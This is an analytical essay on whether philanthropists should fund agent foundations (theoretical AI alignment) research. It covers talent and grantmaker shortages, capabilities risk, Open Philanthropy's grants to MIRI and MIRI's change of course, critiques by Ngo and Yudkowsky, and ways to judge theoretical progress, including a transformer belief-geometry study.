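He is more clearly right about the money now than he was in 2023. According to lukeprog, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but a lack of people to find and check projects is holding them back. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found this puzzling because he could name five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. lukeprog replied that some good organisations want more varied sources of income, some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and others are waiting to be reviewed. Funding gaps therefore remain, but many are due to a shortage of staff time.

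This helps the case for theory less than Manheim suggested. If money is plentiful, a grant to theorists takes little away from experiments, but theorists' low cost is also not much of an advantage. A funder with more money than she can spend should care about what is scarce and how much of it a project uses.

Whether theorists could do other work depends on what employers want. In 2024, MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* sorted researchers into "Connectors", who create new research agendas, "Iterators", who run experiments within existing ones, and "Amplifiers", who make other people more productive. The large AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators with a strong background in machine learning, because they had a long backlog of experiments. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 and found that technical teams still preferred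 Iterators, especially people who could navigate a large codebase and code well under different deadlines.

A pure mathematician is unlikely to meet that description, and retraining might not help much, because she would enter as a junior and there are few junior jobs. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 vacancies at eight safety organisations in June and classes 6% of them, about four jobs, as open to people early in their careers. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles. This is a small sample of advertised jobs, but it is consistent with the MATS interviews, in which employers expected to need even fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years as AI takes over more of it. Employing an inexperienced theorist in agent foundations therefore takes very little away from the rest of the field.

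Losing an experienced researcher to agent foundations may be a significant loss for empirical work. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI will do more of the day-to-day experimental work. Employers already found it hard to hire people with "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions and set priorities with little guidance. Someone who can lead an agent foundations group probably has some of this ability, and the group cannot do without that person. Manheim's argument is therefore strongest for recruits who are less important to the theory.

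He also compared foundational research only with machine learning, but a mathematician in AI safety could instead study why training a neural network leads to one solution and not another, or try to prove that a method of supervising AI would succeed given enough data and computing power. AISI has a team working on such proofs, and the 2025 review estimates that 5 to 10 full-time researchers do this work. The people it names include Martín Soto, whose earlier work on decision theory Kidd had praised. So for at least some agent foundations researchers, the best alternative is theory closer to the systems that companies are building, and a funder has to ask whether agent foundations is better than that.

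### Mentors and grant evaluators

According to MATS, a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors limits the growth of technical organisations more than anything else. Even when money is available, each senior person can train only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Organisations therefore hire only people who need almost no supervision, and they rely mainly on references from colleagues they trust.

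Theory adds to the shortage of mentors only if it uses mentors who could have trained somebody else. A theorist who supervises another theorist takes nothing from a team that runs experiments. But agent foundations has so few senior people that a funder who wanted to triple the field quickly would run out of supervisors long before money. For example, if the field had fifteen researchers, and five of them could each train two newcomers at a time, it could absorb ten newcomers and would then have to wait for some of them to become mentors.

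Evaluating theory grants also takes up grantmakers' time. A grantmaker who directs $30 million a year directs about $600,000 a week. If she spends a week deciding whether to give one theorist $200,000, she delays other grants worth three times as much. The money stays in the bank, but lukeprog says the delay is usually a year. Speculative theory takes longer to judge than most work, and Kidd admitted that he did not really know how to judge it. A sensible funder would therefore pay for a few groups over several years rather than make many small grants that each need a review.

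Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on lukeprog's post, doubted that grantmakers are so scarce. He estimated that there were about 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 people for each, and thought a grantmaker could handle more than that, especially as many grants are renewals. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that the comparison should use the number of people who could be working in the field if they were funded, and that grantmakers spend much of their time finding people to found new organisations. If Abramovitch is right, the $600,000 figure is too high. But theory grants are small, so the cost of evaluating them will be large relative to their size on almost any estimate.

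### Drawing in the next researchers

Research can also be worth funding for the people it attracts and trains, and over a few years this field-building value can matter more than the results. McAleese finds that the number of technical safety researchers has grown by about 21% a year. If one extra researcher and her recruits bring in newcomers at that rate, there will be about 2.6 of them after five years, compared with 1.6 at half that rate. That difference of about one researcher could easily outweigh a modest difference in the quality of the original work.

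The sum overstates what one person can do, since publicity and money account for much of the growth. But it shows why a funder should ask who will be working in the field in 2031 because of a grant she makes now. MATS suggests that training people who can set a research agenda may do more to build the field than training people to join an existing one.

By this measure the recent record of agent foundations is poor. The number of technical safety researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while agent foundations lost its largest employer. The field has few jobs for newcomers, and employers who run experiments may not know how to judge a theorist's reference. Employers told MATS that three-month fellowships are too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. That must be even harder in agent foundations, where a single idea can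 take a year to work out.

On the other hand, people who come to AI safety through agent foundations do not always stay in it. Christiano left for prosaic alignment, and Soto has moved to a different kind of theory. Formal problems can also attract people who would never apply to train language models. The 800 applications to the Alignment Project came from 466 institutions, and the winners include mathematicians and economists, though grants of up to £1 million probably helped attract them. A funder who wants to build the field should look for theorists who teach, run fellowships (as Dovetail does) or write up open problems for outsiders. A theorist who works alone and publishes little may still be worth funding, but only for her results.

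### Could the theory speed up AI?

A better understanding of intelligence might help people build more intelligent systems. Manheim thought this risk was small and counted foundational research among the safety work least relevant to AI capabilities. One of his readers was less comfortable and had kept several ideas private for over a year because they came too close to being useful for building AI. The reader also asked how anyone could know in advance whether studying the limits of planning would help someone write a better planner.

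The question came up again in 2026, in a discussion of Richard Ngo's critical history of the alignment community. Ngo complained that the community had set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities and had mostly done the opposite. He also wanted more research that develops new scientific concepts, including agent foundations. A commenter pointed out that these positions conflict, because concepts as powerful as Ngo hoped for would surely help capabilities too. Ngo accepted that this was "a deep gap that I'll need to bridge somehow", but he still had some intuitions that agent foundations favours alignment over capabilities much more than other safety research does.

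Others pressed him further. One argued that scientific insights can speed up AI more than engineering tricks can, because they apply more widely. The commenter said that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's theoretical work on defining intelligence, for example, had arguably made it possible to understand what AGI was at all. Another reader asked for one insight that would help with alignment but not capabilities. Someone also suggested that classical expected utility theory had sped up reinforcement learning by giving "reward" a clear meaning.

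MIRI's stop-button result is a fair answer to the request for an example, since a warning against one flawed fix seems unlikely to make a system more capable. The same is true of most impossibility results about safety guarantees. But a developer could use a general theory of how trained networks form concepts and goals to improve the networks' reasoning as well as to check their motives. So the kind of theory that developers are most likely to use also carries the highest risk of advancing capabilities. A very early contributor to agent foundations told Ngo that it had little connection with the AI systems now in development and was "only" an extremely fun field. If that is correct, the theory is harmless but also useless as a hedge.

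People also disagreed about what theorists would do if they succeeded. Wei Dai recalled that MIRI had for years planned to build a self-improving AI itself, with a small team that might have included only one philosopher. Some readers doubted that this was a fair summary. Ngo replied that such a plan at least "failed gracefully", because its first step was to understand agents, and MIRI never reached the step where it could have done damage. That is an advantage over spending large sums on systems nobody understands, but it protects people only while the theory remains unfinished.

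Companies already spend enormous amounts on making AI more capable, and 15 theorists will add little to that progress unless they make a breakthrough. Experimental safety research also risks making AI more capable, and sooner, because methods that make a model follow instructions better also make it a better product. Moving money from theory to experiments would therefore not obviously slow AI down. Theorists could reduce the risk from their own work by keeping dangerous results secret, but then they could not use those results to attract recruits, and developers could not apply them.

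## How have funders weighed the bet since 2016, and how has it turned out?

From 2013 to 2024, most paid agent foundations researchers worked for MIRI, and for much of that time Open Philanthropy provided half or more of MIRI's budget. How funders weighed the bet is therefore largely a matter of what Open Philanthropy thought of MIRI. The fullest published explanation of Open Philanthropy's view is a July 2017 memo by Daniel Dewey.

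### Dewey's 10%

Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for HRAD. They found none of their versions persuasive, so in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* he assessed a simple argument that developers who don't understand how an AI system should reason will make catastrophic mistakes.

He first imagined that HRAD became highly mature while researchers did little other alignment work. He gave the theory roughly a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI. He also noticed that few AI researchers championed it, even among those he thought would be excited if it were promising. Given both points, he estimated that a mature theory would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI.

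Dewey doubted that outsiders had ignored HRAD only because MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style, since academics had taken up other topics that MIRI promoted, such as how to make an AI system accept correction. He admitted, as a counterexample, that few professional philosophers had embraced MIRI's decision theory, which he believed was a significant advance in philosophy.

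Dewey then allowed for other alignment research. He most liked the idea of training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which drew on Paul Christiano's work. Such a system could learn people's rules of thumb as well as their logic, and could check with them in unfamiliar situations. It would not need a perfect model of human values, since even a vague one rules out killing the user. Dewey was about 75% confident that this kind of research was more promising than HRAD. If it succeeded, HRAD would have little left to add, so he cut his 20% to about 10%, which he said was the figure that mattered for the decision.

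Dewey did not explain the arithmetic. If HRAD could help only where the alternative disappointed, and the two were independent, the answer would be 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%. A higher figure makes sense if the alternative might require parts of HRAD, which he thought unlikely but possible. He also gave weight to the judgement of MIRI's staff, whom he respected, and thought their view deserved more than a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his own.

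One commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. Christiano replied that the approach was concrete enough to write as code, and therefore easier to criticise.

Dewey's 10% assumes that the theory is already mature, so the chance that a grant would help is lower. In the formula V = p × u × m × d, the 10% combines the need for theory, its use by developers and some of its effect, but leaves out m, the difference that funding makes to whether a mature theory exists. If a grant raised the chance of a mature theory by five percentage points, it would have only a 0.5% chance of producing the help Dewey had in mind.

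Two practical considerations favored funding HRAD in Dewey's recommendation. It was hard to replace, because other funders and AI researchers were likely to neglect it. MIRI was also ready to spend more money, whereas most technical safety grants took up a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time. Against this, Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's safety grants to come from building a field of people who understood both machine learning and its risks, and HRAD attracted few of them.

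Dewey concluded that somebody should fund enough HRAD to keep testing whether it applied to advanced AI, and to give other researchers a chance to become advocates. MIRI's existing size seemed about right to him for this, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. This is close to the pilot that an option argument would support. He said the evidence most likely to raise his estimate would be a case where applying a complete theory of this kind to a real AI system helped someone predict, explain or fix a problem.

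### Four grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14.6 million in general support between 2016 and 2020.

| Awarded | Amount | Period | What set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | A wish to signal qualified support |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | A very positive review of logical induction, and less worry about signalling |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500, including a later addition | 2 years | Averaged votes of a committee |
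| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Averaged votes of a committee |

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this after commissioning expert reviews of MIRI's papers. Most of the reviews were lukewarm. It still thought any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and chose the one that would most accurately signal its attitude.

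Open Philanthropy had a low opinion of MIRI's work but gave it a grant for several reasons. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, so Open Philanthropy might be wrong, and traditional funders were unlikely to fund MIRI if it was. MIRI had also helped draw attention to the alignment problem when almost nobody else was working on it. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. To renew the grant, it would probably want a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the theory, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

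The increase came much sooner, three months after Dewey's memo. The new grant was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the old one. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the main reason was a review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. No comparable expert had been as excited about MIRI's work before. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI safety grants by then, so a larger one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

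Open Philanthropy was not quite rejecting Dewey's advice. It remained sceptical of the research overall, but thought there was now a much more robust case that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", a description that fits a 10% chance. The grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget, which implies a total of around $2.5 million, only a little more than the $2 million MIRI had been spending.

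The next two increases are harder to explain. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) describes how a small group of staff and outside advisers set the amounts. Each member voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. It adopted this method because it was very unsure how large such grants should be and did not think it was providing enough oversight. It also warned that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated.

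In 2019 and again in 2020, Open Philanthropy said that its view of the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI had changed little. But the 2020 award, together with money still due from the 2019 grant, brought its support to $4.38 million a year, about 60% of MIRI's predicted budget, according to MIRI (2020). That was almost nine times the annual sum in 2016. The rising grants were not a sign of growing confidence in agent foundations, especially since MIRI was by then working mainly on something else.

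### MIRI's change of course

According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, agent foundations became MIRI's main focus in 2013. In 2017 MIRI turned to an "engineering-heavy" programme and kept most of its results private. The programme aimed to find practical foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by many small adjustments.

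In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort, partly because it was moving too slowly compared with AI. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

This applied to the private programme and not to agent foundations research, which had continued alongside it. MIRI picked out two pieces of that research as its most interesting public work of 2020. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" are a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the rest of the world. "Infra-Bayesianism", by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, concerns how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered.

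MIRI ended its agent foundations work because it had lost hope in technical research generally. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities. It had become more doubtful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and politicians and the public had responded to its warnings better than it expected. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability, and should first find ways to make themselves more intelligent. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the change, arguing that research was MIRI's real strength and that its experience in agent foundations could help regulators who needed a theoretical framework for safety standards.

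MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size for some years without trying to expand it, then closed it in 2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of work for over a month and had not yet found new funding. By December, MIRI (2024) was saying that progress had been far too slow to prevent disaster, and that only an international government effort to suspend frontier AI research offered much hope.

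Lack of money does not explain the closure. According to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*, the organisation spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and had not needed a formal fundraiser since 2019. Open Philanthropy kept raising its payments and MIRI gave up on its own research, which is the reverse of the problem Adner and Levinthal described.

The theorists who continued this work had to find funding elsewhere. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is the only part of the field whose recent funders are well documented. One of them is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, where Dewey worked, so it still provides a small amount of funding for the field.

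Opinions of the team's legacy differ. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called it "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The ideas may have had that influence, but Dewey's 10% was the chance of helping people build aligned AI, a much harder test.

### Ngo's case against the funders

In his history of the field, which he began publishing in August 2026, Richard Ngo argues that funders backed the wrong people. He mainly compares MIRI's funding with OpenAI's. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years, in a partnership that also gave Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board. MIRI's three-year grant was an eighth of that. Ngo thinks MIRI's early understanding of AI risk should have persuaded any funder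 looking for rare, large successes to give it more money than it could use. Instead, he says, Open Philanthropy relied on the taste of machine learning researchers who did not yet take the risk seriously.

The reason for the 2017 increase partly supports Ngo's view, since Open Philanthropy needed praise from a leading researcher in that field to change its mind. But people can be right about a danger without being the best people to deal with it. MIRI also received millions of dollars a year soon afterwards, and its main programme still failed.

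Ngo also argues that the practical research funders preferred made AI advance faster. Dewey's favourite alternative was closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. According to Ngo's *What just happened?*, alignment researchers at OpenAI developed RLHF for language models. Some of them also worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, because they thought being able to look things up would make a model more honest. ChatGPT used much of WebGPT's code, and someone on the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, who had previously worked on safety at OpenAI, helped start the company's first large language model and then led development of a chatbot called Sparrow.

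Christiano has replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo finds this implausible. He points to OpenAI's report that people preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to answers from an imitation-trained model more than 100 times larger. That result shows that RLHF made models much more useful, but it doesn't show how long the industry would have taken to discover RLHF without safety researchers.

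They had also argued that using up the easy improvements early would prevent a more sudden jump later. Ngo objects that people used this argument to defend speeding up almost every ingredient of AI progress, always assuming that some other ingredient would limit progress. He complains that the community did the reverse of what it set out to do and never held anyone responsible, though he does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

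If Ngo is right about the acceleration, funding theory meant giving up less than Dewey supposed. Moving a dollar from experiments to theory would have meant losing some safety research but also avoiding some acceleration. That would improve theory's ranking, but it wouldn't make the theory more likely to work.

Ngo dismissed agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety and took it up only about two years ago. He hopes that theory can help to align neural networks, which was not MIRI's original reason for pursuing it. Someone who thinks gradual progress defeated the old case for theory would therefore still need to answer his argument.

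### The replies to Ngo

Wei Dai thinks Ngo is too kind to MIRI. Dai argued that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for an attempt at MIRI's old plan to build a self-improving AI. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had that plan by then. Dai cited MIRI's statements from about 2013, the lack of a clear retraction, and a former employee's account of MIRI recruiting for a serious push towards AGI.

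The 2016 grant record gives Dai's argument only limited support. Soares told Open Philanthropy that a budget of $3–4 million would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting ones and some other staff, and that anything beyond that would go into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety. An extra million dollars would probably have bought more theorems, at least at first. But in 2020 MIRI still wanted projects with a real chance of leading to the first AGI systems "being built on alignable foundations". Dai fairly points out that general support pays for an organisation's whole strategy, but a funder who wants only the theory can support particular researchers or restrict what her grant pays for.

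Several readers thought little had come of agent foundations. One suspected that intelligence is too complicated for a theory as simple as those of physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin, though he granted that some fields stay messy. His examples are all successes, so they show that a simple theory of intelligence is possible but not that it is likely.

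Another reader argued that the outlook of Christiano and Dario Amodei had held up better than anyone else's predictions. Amodei led much of OpenAI's early work on language models and now runs Anthropic. The reader also thought technical safety research had become surprisingly good in the past two or three years. Ngo found this bizarre after the autonomous hacking incidents of 2026. The reader then listed the work that seemed most real, including singular learning theory (a mathematical account of how neural networks learn), the beginnings of a game theory for many agents, and a theory that uses cause-and-effect diagrams to define an agent. Ngo replied that none of this was the hands-on work that prosaic alignment had promoted, and that he counted the last two as agent foundations.

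That reply helps his case, but partly by broadening what counts as agent foundations. MIRI's four original topics look less productive than a category that includes any mathematical study of agents. Funders should decide which of the two they are paying for before they count its successes.

A more awkward objection for Ngo is that advancing capability may have been much easier than advancing alignment. If so, almost any community that drew attention to AGI would have sped it up, and the poor result does not show that dividing the money differently would have worked better. Ngo's history describes many decisions in detail, but it cannot show what would have happened if MIRI had been at the centre of the field.

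### Yudkowsky on what funders believed

Yudkowsky blames the funders' forecasts. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he says Open Philanthropy acted as if AGI was probably 30 or more years away and had less than a 10% chance of ruining the world. His examples are Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, whose median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk at around 5%. He recalls staff telling him to expect views like these to decide MIRI's chances of a grant. He asks anyone with contrary evidence to come forward.

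A researcher who had worked at CHAI, a university research group that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed in a reply that these were roughly Open Philanthropy's beliefs in 2020, but thought they had made little difference to its technical grants. Grantmakers usually plan for early and dangerous AI even if they think it unlikely, because their work can make the most difference in that case. Another participant quoted Karnofsky, who wrote in 2016 that he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years above 10%, and that this was important to his decision to make AI risk such a high priority.

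Yudkowsky was not satisfied, and argued that a funder that says the danger is remote will attract researchers who agree, and that others will learn what it wants to hear. The former CHAI researcher recalled that Open Philanthropy's staff had worried about this too. At least one declined to share an opinion with a grantee for fear of influencing its research.

Forecasts with a median around 2050 now look too late, since AI already does a large share of AI research. But earlier dates would not obviously have led to more funding for agent foundations. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed that MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks. A funder who accepted all of Yudkowsky's views would have thought that experiments were more likely to fail, which raises p,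 but also that theorists had less time, which lowers m. If p doubled and m halved, the value of the hedge would not change.

The same discussion includes a rumour that Open Philanthropy deliberately kept its distance from MIRI because academics dismissed its staff as cranks. The grant record confirms part of this, showing that Open Philanthropy chose the 2016 amount as a signal and complained that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream researchers reluctant to work on AI risk. As a result, MIRI may have lost as much as $1 million a year, which would have paid for a larger test of agent foundations while the theory was still MIRI's main work.

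### What one failure can show

A bet with a 10% chance of success fails nine times out of ten, so one failure is only weak evidence that the estimate was too high. A funder in 2017 might have thought the true chance was equally likely to be 10% or 1%. After a failure, she should still give the higher figure a probability of 48%. A funder equally split between 50% and 10% should give the higher figure a probability of 36%. The failure is therefore much stronger evidence against people who expected MIRI to succeed than against people like Dewey, who did not.

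His 10% has not been tested directly, because nobody has produced the mature theory it assumed. MIRI's experience is better evidence about m. A well-funded organisation worked for about a decade without producing such a theory, which suggests that a few million dollars a year raises the chance of one only slightly. The size of the increase is unclear, since most of MIRI's effort after 2017 went into the private programme. And if Soares could not tell whether bad execution or bad theory was to blame for that programme's failure, an outside funder is unlikely to be able to.

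A comment on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* argues that only 10 to 20 people have ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they did not need it, and their field must have looked stuck to them. This is a good reason not to treat MIRI's despair as proof that the problem is hopeless, but it is weak support for continued funding because the same argument would excuse any number of failures.

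The evidence Dewey asked for in 2017 is more useful than the fate of one organisation, because it should appear well before a theory is complete. To use invented figures, suppose a theory that will eventually matter has a 60% chance of having already helped with some real AI system, and one that won't has a 10% chance. A funder who initially gave the theory a 10% chance of mattering, and knows of no such case, should now give it a little under 5%. A funder who expects theory to be useless until it is finished would hardly change her estimate, but she would then have to say what other evidence could change her mind.

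MIRI was spending about $2 million a year when Dewey called its size about right. Today's agent foundations researchers cost a similar amount, roughly $3 million a year, but they work in several small groups with different ideas. If one group gives up, funders will have less reason than they had in 2020 to think the whole approach has failed.

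## How can anyone tell whether theory is making progress?

Paying for research in stages protects a funder only if she learns enough between payments to decide whether to expand or stop. Experimenters usually produce that evidence within months, because their method either improves a model or doesn't. Theorists can work for years without producing anything an outsider would recognise as success or failure. Proofs are an unreliable sign of progress, since a correct one may be useless and a theorist without any may be close to an important idea.

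A funder could look for four signs of progress: outside experts approve of the work, somebody uses it on existing AI systems, its predictions hold up in experiments, or people who start from different definitions reach the same result.

### Neither mathematics nor science

Alex Altair, whose small research group became Dovetail, tried to explain in *Agent foundations* (2025) why the usual standards fit his field badly. Mathematicians may study any axioms they like, while scientists need theories that match what they observe. Altair wants to understand agents, which exist in the real world, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical, and he isn't yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones. When people ask about his experiments, he feels as if they were asking why he hasn't "soldered up a prototype".

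The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and building one to study it could be fatal. He thinks current AI models don't show the behaviour that interests him. He also doubts that more data would help, because people already know the basic rules that AI systems follow, such as the mathematics of computation, but don't yet understand their consequences. He compares this to the theory of computation, which he thinks people in Charles Babbage's day could have worked out without knowing about transistors.

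A critical commenter on the essay points out that researchers can already study two kinds of partial agent, people and current AI models, and that experiments on the models are cheap. If a theory explains nothing about either, the commenter sees no reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI systems, which may be just as messy. Researchers also need data to tell how closely real systems resemble agents at all. And computation may be unusually tidy, since most intuitive ideas have never acquired such a neat formal theory.

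Altair replied that he did not mean to avoid all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions are realistic, and he will look for ways to apply his theory once it makes strong claims. "But I don't even have one yet", he wrote after more than three years of work, adding that he would not be surprised to need a few more. Another reader compared the field to string theory, whose subject matter is also out of reach of experiments. Altair answered that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

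In that answer he commits to a test but gives no date for it. His account of early research is reasonable, though someone working on a hopeless project could sincerely say the same. In the meantime, a funder could ask which assumptions he has rejected and why, since a theorist who is learning something should have abandoned some ideas.

### What the 2016 reviewers could judge

Before its first large grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy arranged an unusually thorough outside review. MIRI picked five recent results, four of them about logical uncertainty. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) and one or two outside computer scientists read each of the four written papers. The outsiders judged qualities such as novelty and difficulty, including how long a graduate student would need to produce something similar. The advisers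 also judged whether the work would make AI safer. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it.

The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had programmed a theorem prover to reason about its own proofs to a limited depth. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people had the background to start such a project immediately. One of the advisers thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because they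 expected real AI systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb and rarely need formal proof. Praise for a theorist's skill is therefore poor evidence that the work will matter.

The experts were good at finding mistakes but had more trouble predicting where the work would lead. One found gaps in a paper's main proof, and MIRI published clarifications. Two other papers, which received poor reviews, dealt with separate halves of logical uncertainty. The method in one kept probabilities consistent with logic, so two claims that can't both be true never received probabilities adding up to more than 100%, even before either was proved or disproved. The method in the other learned from statistical patterns, such as how often 7 appears among the digits of pi. The simplest ways of doing these two things interfered with each other. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*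 (2016) identified combining them as the remaining problem, and logical induction solved it within months. MIRI (2016) took this as a sign that the reviewers had underrated the earlier papers.

Some of them had come close. One adviser wrote that MIRI's difficulty reconciling the two kinds of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting than the paper under review, and might lead to something better. An outside reviewer complained that nobody could tell how far the method's answer after a limited time was from its final answer, and logical induction still has much the same weakness.

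In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares published forecasts he had made before the reviews began. He gave a 20% chance that outsiders would call one of the two papers on logical uncertainty good, and an 8% chance for the other. MIRI expected lukewarm reviews whether or not it had made progress. If that was right, the reviews should hardly have changed anyone's mind. Suppose lukewarm reviews were 80% likely if MIRI had made real progress and 90% likely if it hadn't. A funder who had put the chance of real progress at 50% should then lower it only to 47%.

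Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect poor reviews even of successful work. He thought the ideas that eventually make AI safe would have very simple cores, and that most reviewers would believe they could have thought of them. How difficult an idea seems would then be a bad measure of its value. This may be true, but people who expect poor reviews even when they succeed should name another test that they could fail. Soares hoped MIRI's intuitions would become easier to judge as it built up a record of solving problems or failing to solve them.

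### Ammann's readiness levels

Nora Ammann co-founded PIBBSS and led it until 2024. Commenting on Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), she wrote that she had not been entirely happy with the organisation's research results after two years. She had seen many intriguing theories fail because the people working on them got no feedback from real systems. She still believed strongly in theory, but thought that people who do only theory struggle to tell what to work on next or whether they are making progress.

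Ammann's remedy borrows from the "technology readiness levels" that engineers use to describe how close an invention is to practical use. Ideas at "idea readiness levels" 1 to 3 are still raw. By levels 5 to 7, they have some evidence or output that outsiders can assess, and other researchers have begun to discuss them. Ammann wanted PIBBSS to help ideas move from the lower range to the higher one, mostly by getting theorists to make falsifiable predictions about a real system. She did not define the individual levels, so two people could easily rate the same idea differently. But a funder can still use the scale to ask a theorist whether an unfinished theory has advanced since last year.

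A correct prediction is a lower standard of progress than the practical help with a real AI system that Dewey asked for in 2017. One of Altair's readers described starting from Solomonoff's ideal predictor and predicting that language models would be reasonably good at forecasting sequences produced by random programs, without extra training. An experiment seemed to support this. The reader called the link "very loose", and nobody suggested that it had made a model safer.

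### A fractal inside a transformer

Ammann's best example of an idea crossing the gap was Adam Shai's work at PIBBSS, though she noted that it was fairly mature when it arrived. The work uses computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

Suppose a hidden machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point gives each of the three stages a one-in-three chance of coming next. If she then sees a 1, the machine has printed either its fixed 1 or a random 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so she believes that the random digit comes next with probability two-thirds and the fixed 0 with probability one-third. If she sees another 1, it must be the random digit, because the fixed digit would have been a 0. She then knows that the fixed 0 comes next.

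Her beliefs at any moment are three probabilities, which she can draw as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For some machines, the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a shape that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues predicted that a neural network trained only to guess the next symbol would contain the same shape.

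Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on the output of a machine with three hidden states. The network represented each sequence as 64 numbers. Using a simple statistical fit, they found a flat plane within that 64-dimensional space where the points formed the predicted fractal. The shape appeared gradually during training. It was still there when they fitted the plane on a fifth of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled the labels that matched sequences to beliefs, the points collapsed into the middle of the triangle, so the fit alone did not produce the shape.

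A test on another machine ruled out the explanation that the network stored only its guess about the next symbol. Some beliefs about this machine imply the same next symbol but different symbols later, and the network represented these beliefs differently. Distances between the ideal observer's beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while differences in next-symbol predictions explained only 31%.

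Follow-up work strengthened the result in some ways. Another researcher found the same geometry in recurrent networks, an older design. Someone else hand-built a transformer that solves the task without laying out beliefs in this simple way, so the trained networks could have turned out differently and the prediction could have failed.

The machines in these tests had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. A network trained on ordinary language could not fit all the possible beliefs into its representation. It would have to compress them, and Shai and colleagues did not know how it would do so. They also found the beliefs but not the mechanism that updates them. So far the main practical benefit is for researchers who study the insides of networks. They usually don't know what they should find, but in these tests they can calculate it in advance.

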